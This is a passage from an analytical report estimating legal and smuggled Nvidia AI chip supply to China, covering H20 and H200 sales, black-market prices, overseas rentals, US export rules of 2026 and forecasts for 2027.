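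The same thing seems to have happened with the H20 in early 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, 38% more than its quarterly average for the previous fiscal year, even though the ban came before the quarter ended. The company said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. At $11,400 each, that would have been about 219,000 chips, or 33,000 H100e.

Some of this buying was for immediate use rather than stockpiling. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s to run the models of DeepSeek, which had become popular the month before. Sales figures can't separate companies that needed chips immediately from those that feared a ban, so purchases in the months just before a ban shouldn't be treated as the normal rate.

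Use of AI models kept growing after legal sales collapsed. China's National Data Administration put daily use at more than 30 trillion tokens in June 2025 and about 140 trillion in March 2026, nearly five times as much. Legal imports of H20s were close to zero for most of that time, so they don't measure how much computing power Chinese companies wanted.

### What if the boom had come earlier?

A simple correction shows how much the timing of demand affects the comparison. In the year when the A800 and H800 were legal, Chinese companies bought about 19,800 chips a month. Suppose they had bought A100s at that rate throughout the 28 months of the A100 window:

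19,800 × 28 ≈ 554,000 A100s

554,000 × 0.315 ≈ 175,000 H100e

That is 112,000 H100e more than the actual count and would raise the legal total from 463,000 to 575,000. An alternative is to apply the later period's monthly computing power, 12,900 H100e, instead of its number of chips.

| Assumption for the A100 window | Legal total, H100e | Smuggled ÷ legal, ChinaTalk | Smuggled ÷ legal, Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
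| Purchases as counted | 463,000 | 0.98 | 1.43 |
| 19,800 A100s a month | 575,000 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 12,900 H100e a month | 761,000 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The middle row is more reasonable, because the last row would have required about 1.1 million A100s. At $12,000 each, they would have cost $13.7 billion, more than Nvidia's worldwide compute revenue in the fiscal year to January 2023.

Both corrections are hypothetical. Chinese companies didn't want 554,000 A100s at the time, and Nvidia might not have been able to make them. The later rate also includes some stockpiling. The calculation holds smuggling constant, although companies with 350,000 more A100s might have bought fewer smuggled chips in 2024. Still, weak early demand seems to have mattered less than the H20's low arithmetic speed, since spending the H20 money on H800s would have added about 376,000 H100e.

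### What prices add

Black-market prices help to explain a change in smuggling, as long as there is also some evidence of how many chips dealers sold.

| Price | Chips sold | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | More | Stronger demand |
| Rises | Fewer | Scarcer supply |
| Falls | More | Better supply |
| Falls | Fewer | Weaker demand |

Supply and demand often change together, so the table identifies only the stronger of the two. In 2024, for example, H100 prices fell in China, where sellers had at one point asked over 3 million yuan for a server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* attributes the drop to improved supply and to buyers waiting for the H200.

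The premium over the price abroad is a better guide to unmet demand in China than the Chinese price itself, because a global shortage raises prices in both places. A large premium means that buyers in China want more chips than smugglers are bringing in.

### The H20 ban as a natural experiment

The H20 ban of April to July 2025 is a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't arrange but can study as if they had. If Chinese companies treat smuggled chips as a substitute for H20s, smuggling should have risen during the ban and fallen after it.

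The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips during the ban. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Legal H20 sales, at their average rate, would have supplied nearly the same computing power over three months, about 45,000 H100e.

The match is a coincidence. Three months of H20s would have added about 1.2 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, roughly eight times what the smuggled chips added. A company that wanted H20s for inference could not have replaced them with that many B200s.

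The $1 billion figure also doesn't show that smuggling rose, because no one made a similar count for the months before the ban. Reporters documented it from contracts and interviews, so it is a minimum. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 works out to 70,000 chips per quarter, nearly three times as many as the *Financial Times* found.

Prices fell during the ban. In mid-May, when B200s first became widely available in China, a server with eight of them cost more than 4 million yuan. By late July it cost 3 to 3.5 million, about 50% more than in the United States. One distributor said there was no shortage. Falling prices and plentiful stock suggest that supply was growing faster than demand, even with the H20 off the market.

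Several distributors said that sales of smuggled chips "dropped noticeably" once the United States relaxed the ban, and one said customers were weighing their options. This is the best evidence that smuggled and legal chips compete. But Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips in the same week that Nvidia announced the return of the H20, which could also have reduced sales. If the permits were the main cause, prices should have risen. The report came out too soon after both changes to show which was the main cause.

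When China then discouraged H20 purchases, buyers could have gone back to the dealers. It is unclear whether they did, but chips don't seem to have been scarce at the time. In October 2026, dealers' price for a server with eight H200s was over 6 million yuan, about triple the price a year earlier. The 2025 price was therefore about 2 million yuan, or $280,000, which is close to the manufacturer's price.

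After the US ban, Chinese companies could look for other American chips without going against their own government. But when Beijing later discouraged purchases, it wanted them to choose Chinese chips, so some demand for H20s may have shifted away from American chips altogether.

### What else changed in 2025

The arrival of Blackwell chips is the biggest problem for the experiment. Blackwell made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of its data-centre computing revenue in the next quarter. Smugglers would therefore have had B200s to sell that spring even without a ban, and many of their customers would probably have wanted them even if the H20 had stayed on sale.

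The *Financial Times* reported that buyers were also hurrying to place orders before the United States restricted exports to Southeast Asia. Some of the spring's sales may have been orders that buyers would otherwise have placed later. Dealers also prepared early. The founders of the dealer Gate of the Era set it up in February 2025, when people were already speculating about an H20 ban.

The ban probably increased smuggling, but nobody has measured by how much. Epoch's dealer model assumes higher sales during the ban, which adds about 42,000 chips, or 72,000 H100e, to the simplified 2025 total. Because this increase is assumed, it is not evidence of the ban's effect.

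A better test would track sales of the H100 and H200 alone. Dealers already sold both before the ban, so a rise in April and a fall in July would be harder to attribute to a new product. An analyst would need monthly sales and prices from the same dealers.

### The price surge of 2026

Chips became far more expensive in China in 2026. The table compares dealers' prices for eight-chip servers with prices abroad.

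| Date | Server | Price in China | China ÷ abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan | 1.5 |
| October 2025 | H200 | about 2 million yuan | about 1 |
| Mid-2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.8 |
| October 2026 | H200 | over 6 million yuan | about 3 |
| December 2026 | B300 | $3 million | about 7.5 |

The mid-2026 price comes from OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which gives a US price of about $400,000. The last ratio assumes that the US price hasn't changed since then. The December price comes from 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), which also reports that resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300s. The December price may therefore be an asking price at which few servers sold.

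Scarcer supply is one cause of the high price of Nvidia's B300 server in China. The Next Web (2026) dates the turning point to the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder on 19 March. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* cites four industry sources who blame the crackdown on smuggling but also point to strong demand from Chinese technology companies.

Servers with older A100 chips roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. A crackdown abroad doesn't remove the nearly 200,000 A100s that China had legally imported, so their price probably rose because buyers who couldn't get newer chips settled for old ones.

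Trade data suggest that supply didn't collapse. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that public statistics show about $11 billion or more in suspicious trade in 2026. Servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, not far below Epoch's median estimate of 280,000 for all smuggling in 2025.

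That reading is generous, because the trade category includes ordinary servers and not all of the $11 billion went directly to China. But if even half of the $11 billion was smuggled AI servers, smugglers were still moving many chips while prices more than doubled, so stronger demand must explain much of the price increase. The declared values were also well under half of what dealers charged, so either importers understated what they paid or most of the price increase went to sellers inside China.

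Anyone who estimates smuggling from the value of sales needs prices from the same months. At prices during the H20 ban, $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips. At $1.1 million per server, it buys about 7,300, and at $3 million per server, about 2,700.

High prices also show that the small number of legal imports in 2026 doesn't reflect weak demand. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November, while hundreds of thousands reportedly waited in Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, some companies whose approved H200s were stuck at the border early in the year considered buying from smugglers. Chinese import policy can therefore reduce the legal count while raising the smuggled one.

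### Chinese chips as a substitute

A company that can buy enough Chinese accelerators has less reason to look for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has supplied about 1.25 million chips since early 2024, equivalent to 701,000 H100e. That is slightly more than Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, is probably the next largest supplier, with 470,000 chips but only 70,500 H100e.

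These chips don't replace smuggled ones unit for unit. ChinaTalk doubts that they always reach their rated speed, and most are too weak to compete with a B200 for training. They are a closer substitute for the H20, so Chinese production may have reduced demand for legal imports more than demand for smuggled chips.

The supply of Chinese chips is also limited. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. But these companies can reduce their demand for American chips only as fast as Chinese manufacturers can deliver replacements.

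### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies also rented banned chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's central estimate of this rented capacity is about 1,026,000 H100e, more than 1.5 times Epoch's median for smuggling. King (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* and thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom. Her lower figure comes from reported rentals. For the upper figure, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracts chips that cloud companies don't own or have set aside for American AI developers. The upper figure therefore measures the capacity available to rent to anyone, not what Chinese companies used.

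Without the option to rent computing power, many more companies would have wanted smuggled chips. If buyers had used smuggled chips to replace a quarter of the rented capacity that ChinaTalk estimates, the smuggled total would have been about 257,000 H100e higher, or 39% above Epoch's median estimate. This is only an illustration, because smugglers might not have been able to find that many chips.

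The two sources also serve partly different customers. Large Chinese companies with business abroad have avoided owning smuggled chips for legal reasons. The *Financial Times* found that the main buyers of these chips were data-centre operators inside China, along with smaller companies and firms on a US blacklist. ChinaTalk argued that distance makes chips rented abroad unsuitable for large-scale training, but a reader replied that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

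Chips rented inside China may have been smuggled. Grunewald describes financing filings according to which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China. Moonshot disputes the filings. Such servers belong in the smuggled total, and an analyst who also counts them as rented capacity will count them twice.

### The rental rule of November 2026

A new US rule restricts the foreign rentals. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical exports. From 19 November, data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or end access. AIAIAI.FYI's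 *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that customers and suppliers have already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business.

Prices inside and outside China then moved in opposite directions. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that operators in Asia looked for American tenants. 方 reports that the rent for a B300 in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Chinese companies that could no longer rent abroad appear to have started competing for chips at home.

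However, the rule explains little of the rise in server prices. A week before BIS announced the rule, Downing (2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for B300 systems in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China, which may have pushed some demand towards smuggled chips earlier.

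The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. It can therefore make smuggling harder while giving Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips, and both effects raise prices. If smugglers buy the unwanted B300s in Southeast Asia, prices in China should instead fall as more chips arrive.

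## Projecting legal and smuggled supply a year ahead

Forecasting next year's supply means guessing what two governments, Nvidia and the smugglers will do. 2026 is a useful test because analysts published figures for legal and smuggled chips before most of that year's trade happened, and Nvidia has since reported its licensed sales up to late October.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal H200s to supply about 60% of it, Huawei chips made in China about 25% and smuggled chips about 10%. The remainder would be Huawei chips made abroad illegally through proxies.

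At 2.5 H100e per B300, his figures convert as follows.

| | B300-equivalents | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Everything China acquires | 320,000 | 800,000 |
| Legal H200s (60%) | 192,000 | 480,000 |
| Smuggled chips, published figure | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 90% interval | 2,000–100,000 | 5,000–250,000 |

The published smuggling figure of 20,000 is only about 6% of the 320,000 total, which doesn't match the 10% share. It is about 10% of the legal H200s, but Grunewald probably didn't use that base, since his other shares are clearly shares of the total.

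More likely, the share comes from an average and the 20,000 is closer to a median. A lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from 2,000 to 100,000 has a median of about 14,000 and an average of about 29,000, which is 9% of the total. This is a reconstruction, but it shows that the median and average can differ by a factor of two when a range is this lopsided, so a forecaster should say which one a share is based on.

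Either way, Grunewald expected much less smuggling than in 2025. His figure of 50,000 H100e is about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 and a sixth of ChinaTalk's. Presumably he thought buyers who could get H200s legally would have less use for smugglers.

### The volume cap

The US rule of January 2026 limits a chip's shipments to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates how many chips that would allow. It starts with 2 million H200s sold worldwide and adds AMD's MI325X, which supplied as much computing power as another 97,000. It then assumes that American customers bought 85% of both:

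(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 85% × 50% ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents

An H200 counts as 1.0 H100e, so the cap is also about 890,000 H100e. The 85% is the weakest input because CNAS derives it from the American share of AI computing power outside China across all kinds of chips, and the share for H200s could be different. Changing the 85% by ten percentage points changes the cap by about 105,000 chips. IFP puts the cap higher, at up to 1 million chips.

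CNAS also gives a figure of 2.3 million H200-equivalents for the case in which the US government licenses every chip within the new performance limits, including the H100. However, CNAS thinks officials will approve only the two models that incur the 25% tariff.

The cap is cumulative, so China doesn't get a new allowance every year. American companies had mostly moved on to newer chips by 2025, and CNAS expects their total H200 purchases to grow little from here. Adding 890,000 for 2026 and another 890,000 for 2027 would therefore count the same allowance twice. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), could lead readers to make this mistake because it describes the nearly 2 million chips on which the cap is based as one year's sales.

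### How the forecasts compare with actual sales

The table compares the limits and forecasts with what happened. In March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that US officials had discussed a further limit on sales to each Chinese buyer. The table multiplies that limit by ten, the number of companies Washington later approved.

| Limit, forecast or result for 2026 | H100e |
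|---|---|
| Every chip within the new limits (CNAS) | 2.3 million |
| Volume cap (IFP) | up to 1 million |
| Volume cap (CNAS) | 890,000 |
| Ten buyers with 75,000 chips each | 750,000 |
| Legal H200s (Grunewald's forecast) | 480,000 |
| What Beijing was reportedly ready to admit in July | under 200,000 |
| Licensed sales up to 25 October | 94,000–129,000 |
| H200s inside mainland China by early November | about 40,000 |

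Licensed sales came to 11–14% of the CNAS cap and 20–27% of Grunewald's forecast. They are unlikely to rise much before the end of the year because Nvidia has stopped shipping.

IAPS came close to treating the cap as a forecast. It took Nvidia's decision to make H200s for Chinese customers as a sign that the company could "easily meet" the cap if BIS approved the licences. Nvidia may have been able to produce enough chips, but IAPS didn't account for the Chinese government's role.

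China was already showing signs of resistance to the H200 when the rule came out. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs had told agents the chip was not allowed in, and that officials had told companies not to buy it "unless necessary". Beijing published no formal ban, so it could let in more or fewer chips without changing a law. CNAS compares this to China's fertiliser controls of 2021, which also relied on customs inspections.

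The H200s in Hong Kong make the forecasts of supply look better. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's cap applies to shipments, so chips sent there count toward it even if no Chinese company has paid for them. If 600,000 H200s were waiting there, Nvidia and its distributors had used about 70% of the CNAS cap. In that case, Grunewald's figure of 480,000 would have been too low had Beijing let the chips in. He was roughly right about supply, and his main error was about Chinese policy.

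CNAS describes the cap as a statement of current policy, which the administration can change or exceed at any time.

### Forecasting legal sales

A better forecast starts by listing everyone who can stop a sale. For the H200, that means the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia. If each has a 70% chance of allowing large-scale trade next year, independently of the others, the chance that all three allow it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A forecaster who looks only at the US rule would put the chance at 70%, about twice as high.

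For 2027, three scenarios cover most of the possibilities. The probabilities below are only an illustration.

| Scenario for the H200 in 2027 | H100e | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's halt continues | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Sales resume at about the 2026 level | 110,000 | 25% | 27,500 |
| Beijing admits the Hong Kong stock | 600,000 | 15% | 90,000 |
| Average | | | 117,500 |

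The most likely outcome is zero, and more than three-quarters of the average comes from the least likely scenario. Publishing only the average would hide both facts.

The 2026 figures may already include some of the chips in Hong Kong, since licensed sales exceed the roughly 40,000 H200s known to have reached the mainland. An analyst who counts sales in 2026 and arrivals in 2027 could double-count up to about 90,000 chips.

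Nvidia's forecast matches the lowest of the three scenarios. In November the company had no current plans for further shipments, according to AsiaOne. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). These statements suggest the halt could last, although Nvidia's August forecast of no such sales proved wrong.

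None of these scenarios includes the weaker RTX Pro cards that Chinese companies have ordered. Those cards need a separate forecast, and could matter more than the H200 if both governments allow the shipments.

### Testing the smuggling forecast

Nobody has yet estimated smuggling in 2026 as thoroughly as Epoch did for 2025. The best early sign is the $11 billion of suspicious trade that SemiAnalysis found, enough to buy about 220,000 chips. If the mix of chips was the same as in 2025 and half of that trade was smuggled AI servers, smugglers supplied about 188,000 H100e, nearly four times Grunewald's central figure but within his interval. If all of it was smuggled servers, they supplied about 376,000 H100e, well above the interval's upper end of 250,000.

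His two errors are probably connected. Few legal H200s arrived, so companies that might have bought them still had a reason to buy from smugglers. Forecasters should therefore project legal and smuggled supply together, with more smuggling in scenarios where legal sales fail. If they treated the two as independent, each forecast would look reasonable, but they would overstate the chance that both are very high or both very low in the same year.

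### What the November 2026 rule bars

The rule that BIS issued on 16 November has two parts that matter here, and both require licences instead of banning sales outright.

One part concerns data centres. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,832:

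12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 300 B300s would also reach the threshold. Operators can't stay under it by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. The rule also applies if an operator gets chips for another purpose and later uses them for Chinese customers.

Renting out computing power below the threshold remains legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legality of earlier, larger rentals to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity remotely.

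The other part targets smuggling more directly. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report the transaction. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes the requirement as an effort to reduce illegal diversion.

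A front company in Southeast Asia will therefore have to pass a licence review before it can buy servers, and a second before it transfers them to another local company, though it can still lie in its applications. Smugglers could also use countries outside the five, such as Japan or India, which both appear in earlier cases or shipment records.

The exemption for American companies could be another weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A company with a Chinese parent may not qualify for the exemption, but its ownership may be hard to establish.

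The rule took effect with only six weeks of 2026 left, so it can hardly affect that year's total. A forecast for 2027 should allow for changes to the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and The Straits Times notes that President Trump often threatens China over technology before meeting Xi Jinping, as he was about to do that week.

### Can enforcement shrink the flow?

Enforcement is most likely to reduce smuggling if a few large networks supply most of the chips. Supermicro alone accounts for half of the computing power on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. If the list is representative, arrests in one or two cases that large could remove much of the supply, and the risk of prison may deter others in the industry. Dealers blamed the crackdown for the shortage of B300s in 2026, which is consistent with it working.

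Seizures are a much smaller part of this. Malaysian customs officers found the 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 5 June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They intercepted another 30 on 15 October. At eight chips each, the 102 servers would hold 816. Even if all the chips were B300s, they would equal about 2,000 H100e, or a day and a half of smuggling at Epoch's median rate for 2025.

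Officials believe the October shipment is linked to a syndicate behind five attempts, including the one in June, Fortune reported. If they are right, the group tried again after losing 72 servers.

The number of seizures also says little about whether smuggling is growing:

seizures = shipments × share that inspectors catch

If smuggling fell by half while inspectors became four times as likely to find each smuggled server, seizures would double. A forecaster therefore needs evidence about inspections, such as how many shipments officers opened, before inferring a trend in smuggling from two seizures.

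### Why demand could restore it

Scarcity makes each successful shipment more profitable. Ignoring other costs, the share of servers that must reach China for a smuggler to recover the cost of the hardware is:

break-even share = price abroad ÷ price in China

In July 2025, when a B200 server cost about 50% more in China than abroad, two out of three smuggled servers had to arrive for a smuggler to break even. At the December 2026 asking price of $3 million for a B300 server that costs about $400,000 abroad, fewer than one in seven would have to arrive. This calculation leaves out prison sentences, but it shows why higher prices could attract new smugglers to replace those who have been arrested.

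The halt in H200 sales and the new limit on renting chips abroad both add to demand for smuggled chips. The Hong Kong stockpile could also supply intermediaries. Delivering licensed H200s to their approved buyer without Beijing's permission would break Chinese import restrictions but not necessarily US rules. Estimates should list these chips separately, because counting them as smuggled would change the definition used for earlier years.

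Smugglers can also make up for moving fewer chips by moving more powerful ones. The average chip smuggled in 2025 had 1.71 H100e, compared with about 2.5 for a B300, so smugglers who moved only B300s could deliver the same computing power with about a third fewer chips. They wouldn't need the Vera Rubin generation that Nvidia is now promoting. Its racks hold 72 chips each, so they may be harder to divert than ordinary eight-chip servers.

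The table applies this to 2027, starting from Epoch's median of 280,000 chips in 2025.

| Change in number of chips | Chips | H100e with the 2025 mix | H100e if all are B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by three-quarters | 70,000 | 120,000 | 175,000 |
| Down by half | 140,000 | 239,000 | 350,000 |
| No change | 280,000 | 479,000 | 700,000 |

The middle row seems the best starting point, because the suspicious trade of 2026 would amount to 110,000 chips if half of it was smuggled AI servers and 220,000 if all of it was. If that row is right, enforcement would have reduced the number of chips considerably but the computing power much less. The other two rows are also plausible, and a 90% interval should extend beyond both.

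### Chip-location proposals

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, company statements and signals that a chip sends to confirm its location.

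These options would have very different effects. A smuggler can prepare for an inspection, as allegedly happened with dummy servers in the Supermicro case, while a location signal that worked well would be harder to fake. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced.

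The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

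The bill's chances have improved. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, so if Congress passes it in December 2026, it may have little effect on smuggling before 2028. Chips already abroad may also lack the necessary technology.

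Once location checking works, it should both deter smugglers and raise the detection rate. Known cases could then rise while smuggling falls, and anyone still dividing them by a 25% detection rate would wrongly conclude that smuggling had increased.

### Updating the estimate

When a new case or rule appears, an estimator can work through these steps:

1. **Date the chips.** Assign them to the year they entered China, whatever the date of the arrest or charges. Leave out any that never arrived, such as those seized in Malaysia.
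2. **Check for overlap.** Find out whether the same chips are already in another case, a customs gap or the legal total.
3. **Adjust the detection rate.** Count the new chips as detected, and raise the total only if the size or timing of the case is a surprise.
4. **Read what a new rule requires.** Note which transactions need a licence, who is exempt and when the requirement begins. Then decide whether it changes the supply of chips, the demand for them, the mix of models or the detection rate.
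5. **Revise both flows together.** If legal sales fall, consider how many of those buyers would turn to smugglers, rent computing power or buy Chinese chips.
6. **Replace forecasts with results.** Each quarter, substitute Nvidia's reported licensed sales for the forecast, and check how many of those chips have crossed into the mainland. Keep the old forecast so that its errors can inform the next one.
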